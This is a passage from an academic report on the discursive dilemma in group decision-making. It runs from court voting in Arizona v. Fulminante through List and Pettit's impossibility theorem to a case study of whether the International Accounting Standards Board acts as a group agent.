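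In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) the US Supreme Court divided in a more complicated way. An Arizona jury had convicted Oreste Fulminante of murdering his eleven-year-old stepdaughter, and the judge had sentenced him to death. The evidence included his confession to a fellow prisoner, a paid informant who had offered to protect him from other inmates if he told the truth. The Arizona Supreme Court ruled that the informant had coerced this confession and ordered a new trial without it, and the prosecutors appealed. The justices had to consider whether the informant's offer amounted to coercion, whether using a coerced confession could ever be a harmless error, and whether it was harmless in this trial, where the jury had also heard of a second confession. Their opinions, reproduced on FindLaw, show the following pattern.

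| Justices | Coerced confession? | Can the error ever be harmless? | Harmless here? | Conviction, on their own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Falls |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stands |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | Stands |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | Stands |
| Souter | No | Yes | No view given | Stands |
| Majority | Yes (5–4) | Yes (5–4) | No (5–3) | Stands (5–4) |

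Five of the nine justices would have restored the conviction on their own reasoning, but the Court upheld the order for a new trial. Kennedy thought the confession was not coerced, but he accepted the majority's finding that it was, to give the Arizona court "a clear mandate" in a capital case. He then voted that admitting the confession was not a harmless error.

Votes like Kennedy's are rare. *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts* (Rogers 1996) examines more than 150 earlier Supreme Court cases in which at least one justice could have voted against the result of his or her own reasoning. Until a case shortly before *Fulminante*, only two justices had done so, both in a single case in 1971. Rogers finds the practice alarming because a court that issues opinions claims to consist of reasoned decision makers, and nobody had given a tenable justification for these votes. David Post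 and Steven Salop disagree, arguing that judges should vote issue by issue because counting votes on outcomes gives lower courts no guidance and produces incoherent precedents.

Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, reject both general rules. They propose that the judges discuss which method suits the case and then take a "metavote" on it. The judges would consider, among other things, how serious the consequences are, whether the issues are independent, and whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it. Nash, a law professor whose work Ambro drew on, agrees in *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts* that the method should depend on context, but he expects the judges to disagree about the method too, so he prefers clearer rules. The two cases support at least his view that courts need some rule. In each, one judge's choice of method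 decided who won, and a litigant could not have known that choice beforehand.

### The same conflict outside the courtroom

Courts face this problem because legal doctrine tells them which questions determine the verdict. Pettit argues that any group can face it if its members discuss their reasons and want the group's view to follow from those reasons. He therefore prefers the name "discursive dilemma". In his example, the employees who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective, and the loss of pay is bearable.

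| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the employees discuss the pay sacrifice and take one vote on it, they will reject it unanimously. If a chairperson instead takes a show of hands on each of the three reasons for it and derives the decision from the results, they will give up pay that none of them wants to give up. But if they reject the sacrifice and a safety inspector asks why, reporting their majority views will mean saying that the danger is serious, that an effective remedy exists and that they can afford it, which are all reasons to make the sacrifice.

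Whether the inspector's question matters depends on the kind of decision. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three friends choosing between a French bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa both choose by the food, but Patricia prefers the bistro's and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane also prefers the ribs, but she always chooses the nearest place, which is the bistro. If the friends voted on their reasons, they would decide by two to one that food should be the test, then by two to one that the ribs are better, so they would eat ribs. But nobody would think they should, because two of the three want to go to the bistro.

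Kornhauser and Sager distinguish preferences, on which each person has the final say, from judgements, which are right or wrong by some standard outside the person who makes them. Lisa has no reason to reconsider when she learns that Patricia likes the bistro, but a judge who says that a contract was valid may be wrong. Kornhauser and Sager think that many decisions by legislatures, such as which projects to fund, are more like choosing a restaurant, and they criticise Pettit for giving reasons priority across political life. In *On the many as one*, List and Pettit (2005) agree with them on a number of points and reply that how far public bodies should try to speak with one voice remains an important question. The objection means that the dilemma arises in fewer cases, but the employees still have a problem, because the seriousness of the danger is not a matter of taste.

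Many committees never agree on reasons, and each member supports a proposal on his or her own grounds. Pettit points out that this only postpones the problem of inconsistency, because sooner or later the group's past decisions will settle how it ought to answer a new question. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, give the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If the party also refuses to borrow, the first two decisions commit it to saying yes. A majority may still vote no, for the same reason as the judges: some members supported only the tax cut, others only the defence spending, and few supported both.

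The party has more freedom than the court. It can honour its earlier votes and cut other spending, or it can refuse the cuts and give up one of its promises. Its final beliefs may depend on the order in which it considers the questions, even if its members' opinions stay the same. If the party had considered other spending before defence, it would have promised lower taxes, then refused the cuts, and then found that it could not afford more defence.

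Theorists also disagree about which past decisions a group must honour. Kornhauser and Sager contrast Pettit with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used "integrity" to mean the demand that a political community act on a coherent set of principles, as one person should. Dworkin's ideal judge looks for the principle that best fits the outcomes of earlier cases, whatever reasons the earlier judges gave. Pettit wants a group's present decision to follow from the reasons it accepts. When reasons and outcomes conflict, a group can keep either one consistent, but it cannot keep both consistent by voting on everything. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that an appeal to integrity alone cannot settle whether the reasons or the outcomes should give way.

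### An impossibility theorem

One might suspect that the trouble lies in majority voting and that a cleverer method would remove it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that it would not. Their theorem concerns aggregation rules, which turn the members' judgements into one judgement of the group. They consider four conditions that a good rule might seem to need:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' views, provided that each member's own views are complete, consistent and closed under logic.
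- Collective rationality: the group's views are also complete, consistent and closed under logic. The group accepts either a proposition or its negation, never both, and it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members swap opinions with one another, so nobody's view has special weight.
- Systematicity: the rule treats all propositions alike. If exactly the same people support two propositions, the group accepts both or rejects both, and its view of a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition.

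The theorem states that no aggregation rule meets all four conditions when a group of two or more people judges two separate propositions, their conjunction and its negation.

The three judges are enough to show why. Judges 1 and 2 support "there was a contract", Judges 1 and 3 support "there was a breach", and Judges 2 and 3 support "not both", so each proposition has two supporters. Anonymity requires the court to disregard which two judges they are, and systematicity requires it to apply the same rule to every proposition. So the court must accept all three or reject all three.

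If the court accepts all three, it accepts the contract and the breach, which together imply "both", but it also accepts "not both". If it rejects all three, it has to accept "both", because it must accept either "both" or "not both". But "both" implies that there was a contract, which the court has rejected. Either way the court contradicts itself. It cannot decline to decide the case, because universal domain requires a rule that works for these judges too.

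The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a court that requires two-thirds support or unanimity, or even one that adopts the minority view. One can extend it to any larger odd number of judges by adding pairs in which one judge accepts both the contract and the breach and the other rejects both, since each pair adds one vote for each of the three propositions. With an even number, one can arrange the judges so that "both" and "not both" have equal support, and the rule must then accept or reject the two together.

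The economist Kenneth Arrow had earlier proved that no method of combining people's rankings of several options, such as candidates in an election, meets a short list of modest conditions. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, compare this theorem with their own, which is about yes-or-no judgments on logically connected statements. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, mentions earlier mathematical work on lists of ones and zeros in which only some lists are allowed. One standard example, with the lists (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,1), has the same pattern as the judges' votes.

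Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. A court has good reason to treat liability differently from the contract and the breach, because the law makes liability depend on them. The theorem therefore allows a group to be consistent, but the group must sometimes do without one of the other things people want from a vote. Thomas Hobbes thought majority rule could give an assembly a single voice (his view comes up in the case of Continental Airlines), but majority votes on connected questions may contradict one another.

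### Ways out and what they cost

Majority voting produces consistent group views if the members' disagreements follow a pattern that List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls unidimensional alignment. In this pattern, the members can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands to one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle of the line is then always in the majority. The group's views therefore match that person's, which are consistent.

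The three judges cannot form such a line. Judge 3 alone denies the contract, Judge 2 alone denies the breach, and Judge 1 alone finds the defendant liable. A judge who is alone on a question has to stand at one end of the line, and a line has only two ends. Discussion might bring the judges closer together, as some theorists of democracy hope, though List and Pettit note evidence against expecting this. A group that relies on alignment has no procedure for reaching a decision when its members disagree in some other way.

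A group can also leave some questions open. If it adopts only what its members accept unanimously, it will never contradict itself, but it will often have no view at all. List and Pettit fear "a state of suspended animation" for most groups that try this. A supermajority rule leaves fewer questions open. If a group considers k propositions (counting each together with its negation as one), requiring support from more than (k − 1)/k of the members is enough for consistency. With three propositions, this means more than two-thirds. Each accepted proposition is then rejected by fewer than a third of the members, so at least one member must accept all of them. Since that member is consistent, the group's views are too.

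The required level of support rises quickly with the number of connected questions. A group with ten needs more than 90 per cent support for each view it adopts. The three judges would need unanimity, because two out of three is not more than two-thirds, and they would be left with no view on the contract, the breach or the verdict. But a court has to decide, and so does a company facing a deadline. Even a group that can wait may find that its agreed views imply something that has much less support. It then has to either adopt the implication anyway or not accept what its own views imply.

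A dictator solves the problem completely, since one consistent person's views become the group's views, but then nobody else's opinion counts. List and Pettit describe milder versions, in which someone has authority only when the members' votes conflict, or in which the members can appeal. They think company directors implicitly have this sort of power, subject to a possible shareholder revolt.

The premise-based procedure keeps everyone's vote but gives up systematicity, because the group votes on some questions and derives its answers to the others. The result can go against the majority's view of the conclusion, and in the case of the pay sacrifice it goes against everyone's. The members must also agree on which questions are the premises. These have to be logically independent, or the votes on them could contradict one another, but logic does not narrow the choice much further. One employee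 may start from the belief that the danger is serious and reason from there to the pay sacrifice. Another may start from a firmer belief that the sacrifice would be wrong, and conclude that at least one of the claims about danger, effectiveness or cost must be mistaken.

Under a conclusion-based procedure, the group follows the majority on the decision itself and doesn't have to argue over premises, but it has no official view of its reasons. The employees could reject the sacrifice and tell the inspector only that they had voted against it. This may be acceptable for a club, but it is a poor answer from an appeal court, since other judges have to apply the court's reasoning to new cases. A group using this procedure can also reach conclusions on separate occasions that conflict, as the party's promises did.

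Groups can also assign each question to the member who knows most about it. An electrician might judge the danger, an engineer the guard and a bookkeeper the loss of pay, and the decision would follow logically from their answers. This departs from anonymity as well as systematicity, since the electrician alone decides one question and has no say on the others. It makes good use of expertise, but the group's conclusion then rests on any error a specialist makes, and perhaps nobody else in the company knows enough to notice it.

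Distance-based rules select, from all the consistent sets of views the group could hold, the one that differs least in total from the members' views. For the three judges, we can measure distance by counting the questions on which two sets of answers differ. If the court adopts Judge 1's answers, it differs from each of the other judges on two questions (one premise and the verdict), which makes four differences. Adopting Judge 2's or Judge 3's answers also gives four, and rejecting everything gives five. The rule thus excludes only the last option and leaves a three-way tie between finding the defendant liable and finding the defendant not liable for either of two reasons, so the court still needs a tie-breaker. More generally, the result depends on how one measures distance, and people who disagree about the verdict may well disagree about which measure to use.

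Finally, the members can take a straw vote, see whether the results fit together, and revise them if they do not. The chairperson might tell the employees that their votes commit them to a sacrifice that none of them wants. They could then decide to make it after all, or look again at whether the danger is serious. A thoughtful person does much the same on discovering a contradiction, and the group can decide case by case which view to give up. However, this takes time, and the group has to give up a view that most members held when they voted. The result may depend on who speaks first or holds out longest. Slavkovik remarks that people outside the courts seem to prefer talking until they agree, and that they do not always reach agreement by fair or democratic means.

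List and Pettit mention and dismiss two further options. A group could accept contradictions, or it could refuse to draw the consequences of what it accepts, but either way its views could not guide action. Pettit concludes that groups with lasting purposes have to keep their views consistent as groups, even though this sometimes means departing from what their members think. This report uses the case of the International Accounting Standards Board to examine whether this gives groups minds of their own, and whether strategic voting by members undermines the claim.

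### Which procedure is right more often

If there is a fact about whether the defendant is liable, we can ask which procedure is more likely to find it. Suppose each of the three judges has a 0.7 probability of being right about the contract and the same probability of being right about the breach, with all six judgements independent. The table shows how often each procedure leads to the correct verdict.

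| The facts | One judge alone | Premise-based court | Conclusion-based court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true (liable) | 49% | 61% | 49% |
| Only one premise true (not liable) | 79% | 83% | 89% |
| Neither premise true (not liable) | 91% | 95% | 98% |

Suppose the defendant is liable. The probability that at least two of the three judges are right about any one premise is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.784. A premise-based court finds liability if the court is right about both premises, which has a probability of 0.784 × 0.784, or about 0.61. In a conclusion-based court, each judge votes for liability only if he or she is right about both premises, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The probability that at least two judges do so is a little under 0.49, so the three together do no better than one.

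The conclusion-based court does better when the defendant is not liable, because it finds liability only if two judges each accept both premises. A premise-based court would also find liability in that event, but it can find liability when the conclusion-based court does not, as in the original contract case. It will therefore find more defendants liable, both rightly and wrongly. If each premise is as likely to be true as false, the two procedures are almost equally accurate overall, at about 81 per cent, and the choice depends on which mistake is worse. People who would rather let several guilty defendants go than convict one innocent person have a reason to prefer the conclusion-based procedure, at least where conviction requires every premise to be true.

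With eleven judges of the same ability, a premise-based court reaches the right verdict on a liable defendant about 85 per cent of the time, while the figure for a conclusion-based court falls to about 47 per cent. Each judge alone has a less than even chance of getting such a case right, so adding judges makes a wrong majority verdict more likely. If the judges were right on each premise with a probability above about 0.71, each would have a better than even chance of reaching the right verdict, and a conclusion-based court would improve with size too. Ability can also matter more than the number of judges. Two specialists who were each right 90 per cent of the time about their own premise would together be right about a liable defendant 81 per cent of the time, well above the rate for three generalists.

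A correct verdict may also rest on a mistake. When only one premise is true, a premise-based court of three reaches the correct verdict in 83 per cent of cases, but it is right about both premises in only 61 per cent. In the other 22 per cent, it wrongly rejects the true premise and still reaches the correct verdict. The mistake may not matter to the defendant, but it does matter to the next court that relies on the reasoning.

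### Estimating quantities

Many groups have to agree on numbers rather than verdicts. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 people at an agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess, the middle one when ranked by size, was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, ask what happens when a group has to estimate several connected quantities. They imagine three experts who forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

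| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103 thousand | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Every expert has multiplied correctly, but the panel's figures do not fit together. Multiplying the median output per worker by the median number of workers gives 2,756 billion euros, but the median GDP figure is 2,900 billion. Averages have the same problem, since multiplying them gives 3,090 billion, while the average GDP figure is 3,016 billion. The discursive dilemma can therefore arise even without yes-or-no questions.

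Dietrich and List prove that no rule for combining members' estimates can meet six conditions at once when three or more quantities are connected in a way that does not reduce to connections between pairs. Three of the conditions are universal domain, collective rationality and anonymity. The other three replace systematicity. If the group splits between two complete sets of estimates, the rule must not favour either because of its content. The group's estimate of each quantity must depend only on the members' estimates of that quantity. And if a member switches to the group's estimates, the group's estimates must not change. Averaging fails this last condition even for a single quantity. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but it rises if one of those who said 10 moves to 15.

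Dietrich and List argue that a rule without the last two conditions invites manipulation, which is why the estimate of GDP should ignore what the experts think about workers and output. A panel member who finds the average too low can raise it by reporting a higher figure than they believe. This does not work with the median, because only the order of the estimates matters, so someone whose estimate already lies above the median cannot pull it up by exaggerating. Dietrich and List's second theorem shows that any rule that works for all combinations of consistent estimates, and that nobody can manipulate, must satisfy both conditions. The first two theorems together imply a third, that for connected quantities, no rule that treats members equally and is neutral between sets of estimates can be both always consistent and proof against manipulation.

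The contract case shows how manipulation works under a premise-based procedure. Judge 2 believes that there was a contract but no breach, and expects to lose the vote on the breach. Judge 2 can still get the verdict he or she thinks correct by voting insincerely that there was no contract, so that the court rejects that premise by two votes to one. Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate from the act of manipulation. A judge who cares about giving honest reasons will not take the opportunity, and one who does not know how the others will vote may not see it.

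Dietrich and List's results on accuracy build on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. He showed that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same better than even chance of being right, the majority's probability of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Dietrich and List extend this to medians. Each member needs a better than even chance of not guessing too high and a better than even chance of not guessing too low. Members can meet both conditions even if they are almost never exactly right. If they are also independent and equally able, the median of a large enough group is almost certain to be correct on every quantity. Because the true values are consistent with one another, the medians are then almost certain to be consistent too.

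Real experts are seldom independent, because they read the same reports and talk to one another, and sometimes the shared evidence misleads them all. Dietrich and List therefore prove another theorem with weaker assumptions. They count shared evidence and other common influences as part of the situation, and require only that members *tend* to be competent, meaning that helpful situations are at least as likely as equally misleading ones. Larger groups are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their reliability normally stops short of certainty. If the published statistics are wrong, consulting another thousand economists who rely on them will not help. The same caution applies to the percentages for the three judges, who hear the same witnesses and lawyers.

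Dietrich and List think the median does reasonably well overall, and they suggest two ways to make it consistent. One is to use it only when, of any two experts, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every quantity. The GDP panel does not meet this condition, because Expert 1 gives the highest estimate of output per worker and the lowest estimate of the number of workers.

The other is a premise-based procedure, in which the panel takes the median estimate for some quantities and calculates the rest. If the premises are output per worker and the number of workers, the panel forecasts a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. If the premises are GDP and the number of workers, the same experts' estimates give a GDP of 2,900 billion, and output per worker comes out at about 112 thousand euros instead of 106 thousand. In a contract case, the law determines which questions come first, but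 in a complex system such as an economy or the climate, where each quantity affects the others, there may be no clear way to choose the premises.

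## The International Accounting Standards Board: does a real board have a mind of its own?

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the rules that companies follow when they report their performance and financial position. More than a hundred countries have adopted its standards, and companies listed on EU stock exchanges have had to follow them since 2005.

The board began with fourteen members. A separate technical staff drafts each proposal, and the members then discuss it and vote. They must also respect a "conceptual framework", which defines basic terms such as "liability" so that every standard uses them in the same way. A decision about one standard can therefore commit the board to a position on another, much as the political party's promises on tax and defence committed it on other spending.

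An accountant may say that the board regards a certain obligation as a liability. Realists take this literally, and List and Pettit give the best-known argument for doing so.

### From voting to a mind of its own

Suppose that three board members are deciding whether companies should record a certain kind of promise to customers as a liability. They agree that companies should do so if the promise creates a present obligation and companies can measure its cost. One member thinks that both conditions hold, another accepts only the obligation, and the third accepts only that companies can measure the cost. The board is now in the same position as the three judges, and List and Pettit's argument runs as follows:

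1. A group that wants consistent views cannot settle each question by looking only at its members' views on that question. This is the lesson List and Pettit draw from their impossibility theorem. They think that a group seeking to act as an agent should give up systematicity, because it can't afford to contradict itself or to keep leaving important questions open.
2. Groups whose members hold exactly the same views can therefore reach different judgements. A board that votes on the two conditions will tell companies to record the promise, while a board that votes only on the conclusion will not.
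3. Someone who knows what every member thinks may still not know what the board thinks. Outsiders who want to predict the board, argue with it or put pressure on it must therefore treat it as an agent in its own right.

All of this is consistent with supervenience. The members of the two boards in the second step hold the same views, but the boards follow different procedures, so they reach different judgements because they are organised differently. *The normative standing of group agents* (2012) describes the position as combining realism about group attitudes with the principle that good explanations need no forces above individual attitudes and behaviour. List and Pettit credit groups with a "surprising degree of autonomy", but they call it epistemological, meaning that it concerns what people can find out and explain. They claim that nobody has much chance of tracking a group's attitudes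 person by person.

The third step is the hardest to defend. In the example, anyone who knows the members' views and the voting procedure can work out the board's judgement in a few seconds. The judgement depends on more than the members' views about the conclusion, but a person's beliefs also depend on the person's other beliefs, and nobody thinks this makes them impossible to explain. The board's view might even depend only on the members' attitudes to the conclusion, if attitudes weaker than belief count. A member who privately thinks that the promise is not a liability may still accept, for the board's purposes, that it is one, and the board's view may consist in such acceptance.

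### What happened inside the board

Two critics of List and Pettit compared the argument with the board's history. They drew on interviews conducted between December 2009 and September 2016 with 21 people, 14 of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor, the International Accounting Standards Committee. They argue that these bodies departed from all four conditions of the theorem, and that in every case the explanation lies with individuals.

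Universal domain requires a procedure that works for any combination of members' views. But Kenneth Spencer and David Tweedie hand-picked the first fourteen members, including Tweedie himself, and the former board member Warren McGregor later wrote that the people they chose were "by and large of like mind". The selection favoured supporters of fair value accounting, which measures what a company owns and owes at current market prices where such prices exist. Even so, during the first ten years the members split into supporters and opponents of fair value, with little middle ground. The opponents called the supporters "space cadets", and the supporters called them "dinosaurs".

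This evidence shows that the members' views were less varied than they might have been. However, universal domain concerns the views a procedure could handle, so a board does not violate it by recruiting people who agree. The critics reasonably reply that an accounting board does not need a procedure that could handle members who want to abolish financial reporting, but the three judges ran into difficulty even though their opinions were ordinary.

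Collective rationality requires the group's views to be complete and consistent. The board proposed a revision of IAS 37, its standard on non-financial liabilities, that defined a liability in a way that conflicted with the conceptual framework. When critics pointed this out, the board withdrew the proposal. Yet IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments, already contained a very similar definition, which the board left in force. The members, like people generally, had apparently failed to think through all the implications of many pages of rules.

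A realist can accept this explanation, since individuals also hold inconsistent beliefs without ceasing to be agents. Withdrawing the revision even looks like what an agent would do on discovering a contradiction. But the contradiction does not fully explain the withdrawal, and someone who saw only the published proposal and its withdrawal could not have known the rest. In *Internal lobbying at the IASB*, Morley (2016) studied the Liabilities Project, which produced the revision, through documents, board meetings and interviews with several board members and almost all the staff who had worked on it. Morley found that loyalties within the board, combined with the way it managed its projects, had undermined the work, and that lobbying inside the organisation had left the project vulnerable to lobbying from outside.

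Anonymity requires the group to give every member's views equal weight. According to staff, the supporters of fair value had particularly forceful personalities. They were also native English speakers, while many of their opponents were not and found it harder to argue confidently. Some members influenced the proposals before the board voted on them by discussing drafts with the technical staff outside official channels, giving the staff passages to insert word for word, and helping to recruit staff who shared their opinions.

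The board may have counted all fourteen votes equally and so respected anonymity in the theorem's narrow sense. But equal votes do less to ensure equal influence when some of the voters have written the proposal. In *A model of the dynamic of subgroup influence on boards*, Morley (2024) simulated a fourteen-member board on a computer. Five members dominated the discussion and had disproportionate influence on decisions because of how they argued. They needed to persuade only three of the other nine to reach a majority. Morley offers the simulation to explain how such dominance is possible, and supports its assumptions with interviews and a close analysis of the conversation at two IASB meetings.

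The departures from systematicity matter most to List and Pettit's argument. In 1995 the board's predecessor committee stood to lose its authority unless it won the endorsement of IOSCO, the international body of stock market regulators, which wanted a set of core standards within three years. To save time, the committee copied much of its core standard on financial instruments from the American one. A former member recalled that they spent very little time on the technical content. They approved the text because they wanted the committee to survive, whatever they thought of the text's individual parts. The IASB sometimes held back one standard to improve the chances of another that had little to do with it.

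In these cases the group's position did not follow from the members' opinions on the matter at hand, so systematicity failed. Yet individuals' motives easily explain what happened: they were worried about a deadline or were trading one aim for another. The critics conclude that a failure of systematicity does not by itself show whether a group agent is reducible. They concede that a group's behaviour can be very hard to predict from facts about its members, and compare it with Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. No general method can tell whether a given pattern will ever appear, but once it has, anyone can trace how it arose by running the game step by step. The critics allow that irreducible group agents may exist, and challenge realists to produce one.

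The episode of 1995 can be explained equally well as the behaviour of a single agent. The committee wanted to keep its authority, believed it would lose it without a standard on financial instruments, and took the quickest way to get one. The disagreement is therefore about whether the explanation in terms of individuals makes the one in terms of the committee unnecessary. List and Pettit can point out that it took years of interviews to find out how the board deliberated, while a company that has to publish its accounts in March needs to know only what the board requires. Critics can reply that if "irreducible" means only "laborious to explain", few reductionists would deny that groups are irreducible.

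### A false vote on a tenure committee

*Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) objects to the second step of the argument, which assumes that members vote honestly. In the paper's example, three academics are deciding whether to give a junior colleague tenure, a permanent post. They agree that they should do so if and only if the colleague is a good researcher (p) and a good teacher (q), and they use the premise-based procedure.

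| | Good researcher? (p) | Good teacher? (q) | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's honest view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's honest view | Yes | No | No |
| C's honest view | No | Yes | No |
| Committee, if all vote honestly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Committee, if B votes falsely on p | No | Yes | No |
| Committee, if B also votes falsely on p and C on q | No | No | No |

B wants to prevent the appointment and can see that honest votes will lead to it. B therefore votes that the colleague is a poor researcher, and this becomes the committee's official view by two votes to one, although A and B both think the opposite. If C also votes falsely, about the teaching, the committee will reject both premises even though two of its three members believe each one.

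The judge who votes insincerely about the contract does the same thing. Moen uses such votes to attack the claim that the procedure gives the group a mind of its own. If the members cast false votes whenever it serves their purposes, the outcome depends on what they care about:

| Procedure | All vote honestly | B and C care most about the premises | B and C care most about the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
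| Premise-based | Tenure | Tenure | No tenure |
| Conclusion-based | No tenure | Tenure | No tenure |
| Distance-based | Tie | Tenure | No tenure |

When members vote honestly, the same opinions produce different results under different procedures, as List and Pettit say. In each of the other two columns, all the procedures give the same result. Moen infers that the members are in control, and that the group seemed autonomous only because of the assumption that members vote honestly.

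This inference fails if B and C care about different things. Suppose B cares most about the decision and C about the premises, and each votes as Moen expects such a person to. Under the premise-based procedure, B's false vote about the research blocks the appointment. Under the conclusion-based procedure, C votes for tenure so that the committee will accept that the colleague is a good teacher, and the appointment passes by two votes to one. The outcome again depends on the procedure, even though two of the three members are prepared to vote strategically. Members also need a fairly good idea of how their colleagues will vote before they can tell which false vote will help them.

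Uncertainty about other people's votes can even lead a group to reject a claim that all its members believe. In another of Moen's examples, three members of a political party must decide whether to support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. They have agreed to do so if emissions cause global warming, if cuts will not harm the economy, and if cuts will not intolerably restrict individual liberty. All three believe that emissions cause warming, but B thinks the cuts would harm the economy, and C thinks they would restrict liberty too much. Neither is sure of having enough support on that point, so both vote against all three premises to be safe. As a result, the party denies that emissions cause warming.

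An outsider who saw the party as a single agent would probably conclude that it had misunderstood the science, and might send it some climate data. This would achieve nothing, since nobody in the party needs convincing about the climate, and it would make more sense to talk to B about the economy and to C about liberty. Seeing the group as an agent does hide what is going on in this case. Moen concludes in *Redundant Group Agency* that the interpretive test of agency counts against such groups, because it requires an agent's beliefs to mostly fit the evidence, or at least to go wrong in ways that an interpreter can understand.

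One might answer that individuals do much the same. Moen imagines a woman called Linda who denies that emissions cause warming because she doesn't want to consume less. Moen replies that there are no smaller agents inside Linda, each with its own plan for controlling what she says, whereas the party is made up of such agents. Linda and the party do differ in how their false statements came about, but an interpreter who knew only their conduct could treat both as wishful thinking, and would correctly predict that both will keep rejecting the evidence for as long as the policy is unwelcome.

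List and Pettit accept that a group agent has to cope with strategic voting. One of their remedies is to choose a procedure under which members do best by voting honestly. If all the members care only about the decision, the group should vote directly on the decision, and if they care only about the premises, it should vote on those. Moen objects that the members would then have got the same result under any procedure, so the remedy does not make the group more autonomous. If the members' concerns vary, the only procedures that guarantee honesty are unacceptable ones, such as dictatorship or a rule that can overturn a unanimous vote.

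The other remedy is to change what members care about, by building an ethos in which people respect colleagues who vote honestly and disapprove of those who don't. Moen agrees that a group with such members would control its own judgements, as realists say. But the ethos works only if members know one another's real opinions and disapprove of false votes, which they are unlikely to do when most of them like the result. List and Pettit admit that it is hard to see how to create such an ethos.

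Some groups do seem to have something like a mind of their own. Judge Ambro and Justice Kennedy voted against their own conclusions so that their courts could act coherently, which is the opposite of what B does. But very few Supreme Court justices had done this before Kennedy, and the IASB's members traded one standard for another. How much autonomy a group has may therefore depend on its members' habits, and a group could gain or lose autonomy without changing its rules.

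### "The board decided"

Reductionists have to explain what people mean by a sentence such as "The board approved the standard". Ludwig's treatment of "We painted the house" suggests that the sentence means there was one event, the approval of the standard, and that each member of the board, and nobody else, was an agent of it. Members who voted against the standard can be included because they too took part in the vote that settled the matter. On this reading, the sentence does not refer to a further agent called the board.

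Ludwig also has a general reason for denying that groups act. He holds that an agent can do something only by doing something directly, such as raising an arm. Groups do nothing directly, since it is always some member who raises an arm or signs a paper. On this view, groups perform no actions, and talk of group agents is not literally true. Realists will reply that this requirement fits creatures with bodies, and that Ludwig simply assumes every agent is one.

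The analysis works best for events. The sentence "The board holds that a liability is a present obligation" does not describe an event, and it may remain true after all the members who voted for the definition have retired. A reductionist would have to explain it through what the present members, their staff and the accountants who use the standards are disposed to do. Such an explanation may well be available, but it would be much longer than the original sentence.

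The discursive dilemma can also be used against realism. Agents have to be more or less rational, so the dilemma suggests that aggregation alone makes a group less like an agent. Something has to restore consistency. If it is a fixed rule, such as the premise-based procedure, a clerk could apply it without understanding the question, and it seems odd to call this reasoning. If it is discussion among the members, the reasoning takes place in their individual minds, as Moen (2023) points out in *Groups as fictional agents*. A functionalist will answer that no single brain cell reasons either, and that what matters is whether the whole system detects and removes contradictions.

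In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) replies to three versions of the charge that group agents are unreal. One treats the group agent as an expressive fiction, as Anthony Quinton did when he held that statements about a group's attitudes are metaphors that refer indirectly to its members' attitudes. Pettit uses the argument from aggregation to reply that a group may hold a judgement that most or even all of its members reject, and the metaphor would then have nothing to refer to.

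According to the second charge, a group agent is a pragmatic fiction, because its voice belongs to some person or body that speaks for it. Pettit finds this view in Hobbes, for whom the spokesman might be one ruler or the majority of an assembly. Pettit accepts that a group ruled by a dictator has no mind apart from the dictator's, but the discursive dilemma prevents a majority from serving as an assembly's single voice.

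The third version treats group agents as theoretical fictions. Scholars of international relations often model states as agents with beliefs and desires because the model gives useful predictions, without supposing that states really are agents. Pettit denies that the social sciences could in principle do without group agents. His reply depends on the claim that nobody can trace a group's attitudes to its members, so it is only as strong as the third step of the original argument.

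Moen grants that a group's attitudes are not always a simple sum of its members' attitudes, and that the crudest version of the fiction view is therefore false. But this does not show that the group is in control. Individuals can steer the outcome by voting strategically or by deciding which questions the group will vote on. The IASB members who wrote passages for the technical staff had the second power, and they could use it without misrepresenting their opinions.

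Pettit's account also faces a puzzle about how a group agent comes into being. On his view, people form one when they undertake to reason together as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how they can take this step unless they are already an agent. Gilbert's account of joint commitment faces a similar circularity problem. The puzzle is less pressing for the IASB, since two identifiable people chose its first members. It would be harder to explain how a group of friends gradually becomes a club.

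### Measuring how far a group is one agent

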